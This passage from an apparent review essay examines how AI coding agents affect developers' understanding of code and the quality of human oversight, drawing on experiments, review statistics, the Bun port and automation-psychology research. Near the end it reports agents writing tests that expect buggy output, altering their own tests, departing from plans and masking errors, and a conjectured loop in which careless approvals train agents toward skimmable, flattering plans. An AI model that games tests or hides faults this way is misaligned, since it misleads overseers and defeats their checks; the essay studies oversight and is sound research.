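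Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, gave 21 students a shopping website with 234 files for the part that users see and 13 for the server behind it. The students had to add user registration, which meant changing at least five files. Eleven of them could use ChatGPT and ten could use only the web. Afterwards, everyone sketched how the system's parts were connected and answered questions about the details. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without it.

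Neither result is good evidence that AI makes no difference. Scores in the shopping-website study varied so much among students that a true difference of about 0.2 in either direction would fit the data. In the browser-game experiment, agent users averaged 67% across the four kinds of question and chatbot users averaged 84%. The shopping-website study was smaller and could easily have missed a loss of that size. Unlike people in the game experiment, the students with Copilot also had the advantage of having already taken one comprehension test, and they probably knew another was coming. In the memory experiments, a warning of that kind removed most of the memory loss from offloading.

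The difference may also come from what the researchers asked. Oertel's participants looked for faults in a method they had just produced, and the game-makers answered questions about their own game. The students with Copilot mainly answered questions about an application somebody else had written. They were asked, for example, which file holds a certain function or what would happen without it. Writing 80 lines by hand teaches the writer about those lines and the code they interact with, but perhaps not much about the other 3,700. If so, a developer who writes one part of a large product by hand may understand the whole product hardly better than a colleague who prompted an AI for that part.

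Ten of the 15 students in *Faster but Not Wiser* said Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application, and some thought it made their understanding worse. One explained that it let them write code without thinking about the other parts it interacted with, which "didn't help me understand the codebase as a whole." Another described using "my knowledge of the larger picture" while the AI handled the smaller tasks. That student passed nine of the 13 tests for the feature but scored zero out of four on predicting what would happen if certain pieces of code were removed. One student's results are weak evidence, but knowledge of the larger picture should include some idea of how the parts depend on each other.

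A larger experiment suggests that people first lose their understanding of the reasons behind their code. According to a newsletter summary, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, 69 participants did one coding task with AI and one without, then answered questions about their own code without any help. AI cut the odds of a correct answer by about 40%. The loss was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why the participant had implemented something in a certain way, and not for questions about where the code did a certain thing. It was greatest on the task where AI helped most, writing a set of tests from scratch. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the other evidence, but they fit Naur's emphasis on the reasons for a design.

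### What the people who understood more did

In both smaller studies, individuals differed far more than the groups did. *Faster but Not Wiser* split its 15 students at the median comprehension score after the Copilot task. The eight students in the upper group went straight from writing code to looking at code an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times in the lower group. They spent 21% of the session writing code and 8% reading Copilot's answers, while the lower group spent 11% and 24%.

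"Writing code" in these figures includes accepting a suggestion from Copilot or pasting in its answer, so the upper group didn't necessarily type more of the program by hand. These students stood out because they added a piece of code, whatever its source, and then looked at it alongside the surrounding code. A reviewer can do that too, but the chat window shows the new code without the code it has to work with.

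Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their students into three types. Three "self-sufficient" students could do the whole job without AI. Ten "understanding-gated" students worked out the system and a plan on their own but needed help carrying it out. The other eight, whom the researchers called "AI-steered", tended to let the AI decide what to do next, or to flounder if they had no AI. Average comprehension was 0.73 for the self-sufficient students, 0.76 for the understanding-gated and 0.36 for the AI-steered. Seven of the eight AI-steered students drew the system with parts missing or wrongly connected.

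That result is weaker evidence than it looks that letting an AI lead destroys understanding, because it is partly circular. The researchers assigned the types partly on the basis of the comprehension scores and sketches, so a student who understood little was more likely to be classed as AI-steered. Three of those eight students also had no access to AI during the task, so using it that day can't explain why they understood so little, although habits formed over years of using AI could have contributed.

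The understanding-gated students come closest to what people hope an overseer will be. Those with access to ChatGPT read the code before asking for any, used the AI as a tutor and adapted its suggestions instead of pasting them. But only three of the ten understanding-gated students finished the first task, compared with four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT. The understanding-gated students with AI lost time evaluating suggestions and debugging, and several of those without it got stuck on details of the programming tools. None of the AI-steered students finished a second, similar task in which nobody could use AI. The three students who did finish it were all self-sufficient.

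None of these studies assigned people to check more or paste less, so the habits may simply be what capable programmers do. Students who know more about web development can tell what is worth checking. Shen and Tamkin's randomised trial of developers learning a new library, which found lower quiz scores with AI, also let people choose how they used it. An experiment to test whether checking causes understanding would randomly assign half the participants to inspect each change alongside the surrounding code, then compare the two groups.

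### How many faults use up the time saved

The figures from Oertel and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when weaker understanding would cancel the time an AI saves. The assistant cut programming time by 610 seconds, from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. On the raw averages, a later fault takes 23.3 seconds longer to find in assisted code than in self-written code (60.4 minus 37.1). A developer would therefore have to find about 26 faults (610 divided by 23.3) before the slower searches cancelled the time saved. On the modelled averages, the difference is 9.1 seconds, and the developer would have to find about 67 faults.

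The two answers differ because a few searches were very slow, including one in assisted code that took more than 300 seconds per fault. The model gives these less weight, which is reasonable for describing a typical search. The raw average is better for adding up hours, because the slow searches take up a developer's time in full. Either way, a method of this size will hardly ever have 26 faults, so on this calculation the assistant is well worth using.

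But the calculation includes only the faults people found. Participants missed 28 of the 140 faults in assisted code and 16 of the 140 in their own, or about one extra missed fault for every three people. If each missed fault takes half an hour to deal with later, the extra ones add an average of about ten minutes per person, which cancels the saving. This estimate is harsh, because it assumes four faults in a short method that has already passed its tests, and most such methods have fewer. It does show that missed faults probably take up more time than the extra seconds of searching, since a fault in payment code that reaches customers can take days to fix.

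The sum is even less reliable for a large system. Participants knew which method contained the faults and could read all of it in a minute or two. In a real product, a developer usually starts from a symptom, such as a customer who paid twice, and must work out which of several hundred files to open. Someone who doesn't know how the parts fit together may spend an afternoon looking for a file that a person who does might open first, so weak understanding could add hours per fault instead of seconds. Even the few participants in Oertel's experiment who saw little difference in tasks this small expected it to grow with the size of the task.

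Other factors reduce the author's advantage. Authors forget, and many faults turn up long after the code was written, when much of that advantage may be gone. In most companies the person who fixes a fault often isn't the one who wrote the code, and a colleague's handwritten method is as unfamiliar to that person as a generated one. Developers can also ask an AI to look for the fault, which the experiment didn't allow. Nobody has measured the combined effect of all these factors in a large system over months, so the figures of 26 and 67 are best read as estimates for a short method on the day someone wrote it.

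The same results can also be used to argue for overseeing AI work. Participants could produce 1.7 methods with the assistant in the time it took to write one by hand, and they later found 80% of the faults in assisted code, compared with 88.5% in their own. Per hour of work, the people using AI may have got to know more code, and nearly as well. But they spent almost fifteen minutes on each method. A coding agent can write dozens in that time, so an overseer who tries to keep up has only seconds for each.

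## When output grows faster than anyone can read it

Even an overseer who reads carefully can lose track of a product that grows faster than they can read. When people wrote all their code by hand, somebody had to think of every line, so although a developer might not know a colleague's part of the program, the colleague could explain it. With coding agents, a line can enter the program without any person having written or read it.

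### A simple model

Suppose, for illustration, that a team's agents produce 40,000 lines of code a week and the team has time to study 10,000 of them properly. After ten weeks, the team has studied 100,000 of the product's 400,000 lines, or 25%, even though every review was careful and the team knew more code each week. If the team had started with an older system of 200,000 lines that it knew thoroughly, it would know half the product after ten weeks (300,000 of 600,000 lines), and the share would keep falling towards 25%.

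People also forget. If the team forgets 5% of what it knows each week, its knowledge stops growing at 200,000 lines, because it then forgets 10,000 lines a week, as many as it can study. Rewriting code has the same effect, since knowing how a function worked is of little use once an agent has replaced it.

If five people have each studied different code and one leaves at the end of week ten, the team loses a fifth of its knowledge and a fifth of its reading time.

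| | After 10 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines produced | 400,000 | 2,080,000 |
| Understood, if nobody forgets or leaves | 100,000 (25%) | 520,000 (25%) |
| Understood, with 5% forgotten each week | 80,000 (20%) | 186,000 (9%) |
| Understood, with forgetting and one departure | 64,000 (16%) | 149,000 (7%) |

The team could protect itself against departures by having two people study every line. It would then cover only 5,000 new lines a week and would know 12.5% of the product after ten weeks, even if nobody forgot anything.

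In some ways the problem is less serious than the model implies. Some lines matter more than others, so if the 10,000 lines the team studies each week include everything that handles payments, 25% may be plenty. Developers have always relied on libraries they never read. Someone who directed an agent also knows something about the code without studying it, as the fault-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues showed. But knowing a quarter of the lines can also be less useful than it sounds. Many faults arise where two parts meet, and a team that chose its reading at random would know both sides of a connection only about 6% of the time (a quarter of a quarter).

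Higher output does no harm in this model if reading keeps pace. Developers who no longer write code by hand have more time to read it, but whether they use that time to read is an empirical question.

### How much AI writes at the laboratories

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collected AI laboratories' own figures for how much of their code AI writes. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave a figure of 80% in an interview.

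These percentages don't measure how much code there is. If AI writes four-fifths of the code but the total stays the same, people have no more to read than before and more time to read it.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. By Anthropic's definition, this means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this doesn't require the person to understand the work. A person can clearly approve results without understanding them. Correcting Claude's course takes at least some idea of what the work should achieve, but a person can have that without knowing how the code achieves it.

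Some staff at AI laboratories describe this happening in their own work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. Bodkin and colleagues quote these people to support a proposal to audit what laboratory staff understand, so the quotations show that some staff have this experience but not how common it is.

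### A company that set out to double its output

The best evidence on what happens to review comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

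The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI. To account for company-wide trends, they also tracked colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, doubling after roughly nine months. The company as a whole came close to its target in April 2026. The additional pull requests were larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But developers chose when to start and how heavily to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

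By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, but output per developer had only doubled. A high AI share therefore doesn't imply a surge in output like the one in the model. The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines, or very roughly 20,000 lines a week across several hundred engineers. That average includes the months before most of them used AI, and it excludes lines that replaced existing ones.

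Even so, doubling the output strained review, with each reviewer handling about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered a larger share of pull requests than people did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. A reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say about it, but if developers had used the time they saved to read each other's changes, they would probably have commented on them more.

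The share of pull requests that merged can't have changed much, because He and colleagues got almost the same estimate when they counted only merged ones. The rates of reverts (changes undone after merging) and later fixes stayed flat.

The flat revert rate suggests that developers weren't merging more changes that obviously broke the product, since they would probably have reverted more if they had. It is much weaker evidence that they understood the code. To revert a change, a developer has to notice that it broke something but doesn't need to know why, and faults that nobody notices don't lead to reverts. Automated reviewers may also have kept faults out without teaching developers anything, in which case the rate would stay flat while understanding fell.

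AI-authored pull requests rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so much of this code was less than six months old when the study ended. Most of the people who directed the work had probably not yet left or forgotten the code. As with Naur's dead programs, a loss of understanding may not show until somebody asks for a difficult change.

### Comments per line in open-source projects

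Bodkin and colleagues measured review in open-source AI projects, where review comments are public. Their sample covered 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations. For merged pull requests that somebody other than the author had reviewed, they counted the comments people had attached to particular lines and divided by the number of lines changed. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before the agents they could detect came into use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

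The first row of the table below gives their results, and the other two rows follow from the totals they report. The table leaves out accounts that submit pull requests in bulk.

| | First quarter of 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines changed per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

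Comments per line fell by more than half, but comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, so most of the decline comes from larger pull requests rather than from reviewers saying less about each one. One would expect this from reviewers who are about as conscientious as before but have far more to read. It is still a problem for understanding, because someone who comments once on 770 lines has probably thought about a smaller share of the code than someone who comments once on 250.

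Bodkin and colleagues found much the same decline in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter they studied, so it isn't due to new projects joining the sample. They have no data between the two periods, so they can't tell when the decline began. They also can't attribute it to AI with much confidence, because comments fell on pull requests with no detected AI too. Some of those surely contained AI-written code, since the researchers looked for traces such as a "Generated with Claude Code" footer, which many ways of working don't leave. The 17% of pull requests they identified in the second quarter of 2026 is therefore a minimum.

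The share of pull requests that received any human review stayed near 80% where the researchers detected no AI, and was 71% in June 2026 where they did. For the bulk accounts, which merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, it fell from about half in early 2024 to 20%. But when the researchers weighted repositories by number of contributors instead of number of pull requests, the gap between AI and other pull requests disappeared, and the figure for bulk accounts was 44%, about the same as in early 2024. A few very busy repositories seem to account for much of the change.

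Comments are also only a rough sign of attention. Reviewers may discuss a change in a chat or leave remarks about style to an automated tool. The line counts also include generated files that nobody would read anyway. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a fall in such measures doesn't prove people understand less, and that steady measures wouldn't prove they understand enough.

In the same study, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor nearly tripled, from about 6,300 lines in the first quarter of 2024 to 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. That is still fewer than 1,400 lines a week, which one person could study if they made time for it.

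### Putting understanding off

Many teams know they are falling behind. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build coding agents and surveyed 80 practitioners. Eighteen of the interviewees also used such agents in their daily work. One of them, with more than 16 years' experience, had written no code by hand in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines.

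Another said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "People have started to give up" on reading them. A team in this position can hold the code back until somebody has read it, or merge it and hope to understand it later. If the code works, merging it has an immediate benefit, while the harm from not understanding it is uncertain because the team may abandon the feature or somebody else may end up maintaining it. One interviewee knew there was a "landmine" in the AI-generated code but felt there was no choice except to keep moving.

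Lyu and colleagues use "comprehension debt" to mean understanding that a team knowingly postpones, which is narrower than cognitive debt as Tavantzis and colleagues define it. The practitioners' articles that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed describe several pressures to postpone. Accepting code takes no effort but understanding it does, so deadlines encourage developers to accept code without understanding it. One writer admitted that AI-assisted code feels safe because it looks more polished. Another argued that when there is more code than people can review in depth, they usually review it less deeply. Developers also learn about one another's work through review, so shallower reviews spread less knowledge within the team.

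Vague requests make this worse because an agent can turn a half-formed idea into a lot of plausible code before the developer has decided what they want. To understand the code, a reviewer then has to work out what it should do as well as what it does.

Postponing the work of understanding code can be a reasonable bet. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues compared a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. By those figures, which are illustrative, an hour spent understanding a component saves time on average only if the chance of needing such a fix is above about one in four. For much code the chance is lower, especially for prototypes that a team will soon throw away.

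But this bet becomes riskier as the code grows. One interviewee said agents tend to add conditions to long functions instead of reorganising them. Another found the same thousand lines in two places, along with an old version the agent had never removed, so readers had to understand both. Once a program has this kind of complexity, it's hard to tell which parts are unnecessary. Some practitioners also report that the difficult work goes to the few people who still know the system well, so losing one of them does more harm.

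In response, some interviewees paste bugs into an AI agent, let it repair them and run the tests. Only 53.9% of survey respondents rated this as effective, the lowest rating for any of the 12 practices in the study. More (67.1%) thought well of what Lyu and colleagues call regenerative software, in which a team keeps the specifications and tests and has AI write the code again when necessary. The team would then have to understand the specifications instead of the code, so it would have far less to read. But the agent may decide differently each time on anything the specifications don't cover.

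The interviewees built agents for a living, and 15 of the 20 worked for large technology companies, so they may tolerate unread code more readily than most developers. Their work also gave them little reason to exaggerate the problems unread code causes.

### One engineer and a million lines

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, provides some evidence about replacing code while keeping the tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The language Rust catches many such mistakes before the program runs, but Sumner thought a small team would need a full year to translate Bun by hand.

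*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The original code had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files, and the resulting pull request added more than a million lines. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of an Anthropic model, so this isn't a neutral account.

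Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the rules in a guide, which Sumner read. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others, given only the changes and not the translator's reasoning, looked for faults. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the writing took about two days, and Claude then fixed some 1,600 compiler errors in around 12 hours. Sumner monitored the work and read samples of the output. When something went wrong, he usually had Claude change its instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

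He can't have read most of the result. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, a million lines would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Even if he had read day and night for all 11 days, he would have covered only about a tenth of it.

But Sumner knew a great deal about the program without reading the new code. He had designed Bun, and he chose a mechanical translation that kept its structure, partly so that his team could still maintain it. Anyone who knew why a Zig file existed would therefore know the purpose of the Rust version. He also knew the process well, having worked out the rules with Claude and monitored the work for most of the 11 days. The port produced a huge amount of code but involved few new design decisions. If agents had added a million lines of new features, his earlier knowledge would have covered much less of the code.

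Without reading the code, Sumner couldn't know how Claude had handled the places where Rust works differently from Zig. In one translated file, Rust would have freed memory while another library was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but one of the reviewing copies of Claude caught the fault. Sumner could learn about that fault from the record, but not about any that the reviewers and the tests both missed.

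Bun's test suite makes about a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the team could run the same tests on both versions. Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June 2026 and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a software developer, checked his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files in it. If many people can use the new version without noticing, that is good evidence that it behaves like the old one, but not that anyone could explain the new code.

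The port may also have reduced how much the team needs to understand. With Zig, developers had to check by hand where the program freed each piece of memory and whether it did so only once. The Rust compiler now does much of that checking, except in the parts marked "unsafe", where Rust leaves some of it to the programmer. Sumner plans to reduce the unsafe parts gradually, and somebody will have to understand them to do that.

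## Attention, shortcuts and the ability to take over

While Claude translated Bun, Sumner followed the work closely enough to change Claude's instructions when something went wrong. An overseer who returns to an agent after an hour must first find out what it has been doing. Psychologists began studying this problem decades before coding agents existed, in people who spent most of their working day watching a machine and occasionally had to take over from it.

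### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make its operators' work harder. Engineers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to specify, so the rest is left to the operators. The operators mostly monitor the automatic control, and take over or call somebody when it isn't working.

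Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. But skills fade without practice, so an operator who has only watched for years may have no more skill than a beginner.

The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge pointed out that people who run a plant by hand keep conclusions in their heads rather than raw readings. For example, they know that a tank will be full in ten minutes and that they will then have to open a valve. Building up this knowledge takes time, and some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do it. When automatic control fails suddenly, the operator has to act without this knowledge.

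Watching for failures is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

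Even an attentive operator may be unable to assess the machine's decisions. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, often by weighing more factors faster. The operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly concludes from her work that monitors without skill wouldn't know what they were looking for.

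Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, a controller may keep the level steady by opening the inlet further, and the operator sees nothing unusual until the inlet is fully open. A coding agent does something similar when it makes a program ignore an error instead of fixing the cause.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get almost no practice in ordinary work. She knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

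Bainbridge based her argument on other people's experiments and did not test it herself, and how well it applies depends on how quickly the overseer must act. She said that a process that can be stopped with little loss should just stop when it fails. A lot of software work is like that, since a developer can leave a pull request until morning or undo a change. Her argument applies more directly when a product fails while customers are using it and nobody remembers what the agent changed.

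### Situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley studied the running knowledge that Bainbridge described. She called it situation awareness and divided it into three levels. At level 1 a person perceives the relevant facts, at level 2 they understand what the facts mean, and at level 3 they can anticipate what will happen next.

An air crash near Strasbourg in 1992 may illustrate the difference. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list it as a possible case of a crew entering a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. A pilot who reads the number correctly but takes it for an angle has perceived it without understanding it, and will expect the aircraft to descend much less steeply than it does.

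In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested what happens when people must take over from an automated system. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions using rules drawn from specialists. The researchers varied how much of the decision-making the system did, then made it fail.

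In Endsley and Kiris's study, people who had relied on more automation took longer to decide once they had to work without it, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The loss was in level 2 awareness, which is understanding what the facts mean for the decision. Participants still knew the facts themselves. Those who had kept more control lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working through the information and were only receiving it.

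If they are right, showing an overseer more of what an agent does won't be enough. But the experiment was short and artificial, and the problem it found was slower decisions, which matter less to a code reviewer than to a pilot.

### More automation, worse recovery

Individual experiments on this question disagreed, so Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A correlation of 1 means that a measure always rose with automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

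| | Average correlation with more automation | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after taking over | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 0.056 |

More automation clearly helped while it worked. The evidence that it harmed recovery and awareness is weaker. The tests were one-tailed, meaning that they could detect an effect only in the expected direction, and neither result would be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-tailed test. Results also varied among the 11 experiments that measured awareness. Awareness was lower with more automation in five, unrelated to it in four and higher in two. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, in which people were more aware of the situation when the computer chose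 between options for them.

Onnasch and colleagues thought the harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. A tool that explains a function or points to a suspicious line is still only analysing information, but an agent that decides how to change the function and then changes it goes well beyond analysis.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, where the parts interact in ways nobody can foresee. Most coding agents work on similarly complex products, so the figures in the table are a reason to expect trouble with recovery but a poor guide to how much.

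### Complacency and automation bias

People who oversee a system that usually works tend to check it less. Researchers call this automation complacency when people check less than the system's error rate warrants. Skipping a check isn't necessarily complacent, since reading every harmless command an agent proposes would waste time.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated the effect in 1993 with a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it varied. The problem disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task, so a developer who runs several agents at once, or answers email while one works, is more likely to miss mistakes than one who only watches a single agent.

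Automation bias is a tendency to follow an automated system without looking for contrary evidence, or even against evidence one already has. It can lead people to take a wrong action because the system recommended it, as when a developer deletes a table the agent labeled unused although the logs show customers using it. It can also lead people to fail to catch a problem because the system gave no warning, as when a reviewer merges a faulty change because the automated reviewer flagged nothing.

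### Busy without checking what matters

Overseers can be complacent while appearing busy. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom kept prompting and approving without thinking about the content. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it was just "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever hadn't worked. Some did this knowingly on work that hardly mattered, while others realised it only later, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

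The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the coding agent produced one correct solution, one with a fault that made the compulsory tests fail, and one with a fault that the tests missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

One task was to add up a member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled payments. In the version with the silent fault, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

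Participants fixed the silent fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. The table shows how far they got.

| | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something the task could plausibly get wrong | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it after these steps | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it, including by other routes | 10 | 18 |

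In 37 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, the participant had done extra checks. In 23 of them the checks were generic, such as running the same example again or asking the agent to "check" its code. In another five, participants produced output that showed the fault and didn't recognise it. Bainbridge described much the same problem in operators who copied numbers into a log without noticing them.

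Participants were usually unaware of what they had missed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but repairing a fault takes time, so this doesn't show that slower reading would have helped. They also spent 62% of the time not typing when they succeeded and 43% when they failed, so anyone who judges oversight by visible activity could mistake worse oversight for better.

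More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had failed its tests, but only one of 11 when they had completed a correct task between the failure and the silent fault. This is consistent with a single success restoring trust, but only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

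The 39% overall success rate is weak evidence of how often working developers miss faults. Success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so different faults would have given a different average. The agent's first attempt was also wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious than a good agent would. On the other hand, nothing serious depended on the code, and one participant admitted to checking less for that reason.

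### Plans and passing tests as proof

Experienced developers take shortcuts in their own work too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the 17 rarely watched an agent while it worked, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They relied on instructions and plans beforehand, and on review afterwards.

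The developers found review hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to make a change as small as a font size. When they asked the agent to correct something, they also had to reread the code, since the agent might have changed other parts too.

Several developers therefore treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One looked at the plan and the result and said of everything else, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of reading, and a plan can show whether the agent understood the request. But agents sometimes depart from their plans, and a plan to "process refunds" fits both the correct and the faulty billing code in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

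Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer, like the practitioners who favoured regenerative software, thought people could treat the code as a "complete black box" if they took full responsibility for the tests and the specification. The silent faults show that a program can easily pass its tests while doing the wrong thing.

Passing tests prove even less when the agent also wrote the tests. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) cites experiments in which language models often wrote tests that expected whatever the program already did, so buggy code passed. An agent that fails to subtract refunds might then write a test that expects refunds to change nothing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) adds that agents may alter their own tests. A pass is stronger evidence when someone who knows what the product should do has written the test, or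 at least read it.

The developers also skimmed summaries, lists of functions and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble. Some trusted the agent most where they knew least. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line. They said the code "looked legit" but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code. Another ran the same prompt through two agents and felt safer when the agents agreed, though two agents can misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

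Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these habits necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can follow, rather than laziness. That seems fair for prototypes, where several developers cared only whether the code ran. But the shortcuts can still be inaccurate, and interviews can't show how many faults they let through. One developer on a larger system instead read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked.

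### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that agents produce so much material, and ask for approval so often, that people stop thinking carefully about what they approve. In their account, this gradually weakens people's understanding and judgement, leaving them least able to step in at critical moments. They conclude that developers should take the mental demands on overseers as seriously as the capability of agents.

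They also describe a loop that could make the problem feed itself:

1. A tired overseer, or one who has lost track of the work, approves a plan because its explanation reads smoothly.
2. The developer of the agent counts the approval as a sign that the plan was good.
3. Training on such approvals favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. These make the next overseer less likely to look closely.

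Researchers have measured parts of the first step. Experiments with older automation found that people lose awareness when a machine takes over decisions. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people confidently accept faulty code from an agent, but they didn't show that overseeing made anyone worse at it. Their participants improved within one session, fixing 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, though they saw their results between rounds, which overseers at work seldom do. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, but Samir Passi is an author of both papers, and interviews from a single summer can't show a decline over time.

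The steps that involve training are largely conjecture. Developers train language models on human ratings, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred models that flattered them. Training on approvals could therefore plausibly favour plans that people like over plans that they can check. But Mitchell and colleagues cite no experiment in which careless approvals changed how an agent wrote its plans, and they call the loop "potential". A developer could test it by training two copies of an agent, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from tired ones, and comparing how often people caught faults in each copy's plans.

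Mitchell and colleagues mention that developers are moving towards training models on feedback from other AI systems, which they see as another reason not to rely on human feedback to correct the models. This shift would also weaken the feedback loop they describe, because careless human approvals would have less influence on training.

Much of their evidence on declining skill concerns people who used AI to write or to answer questions, not people who oversaw agents. It supports the claim that handing over thinking leaves people less able to do it, but it doesn't show that oversight harms them. A developer who reads every line is still practising how to read code, so the slogan fits that developer much less well than someone who approves code without reading it.

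### Whether people will adapt

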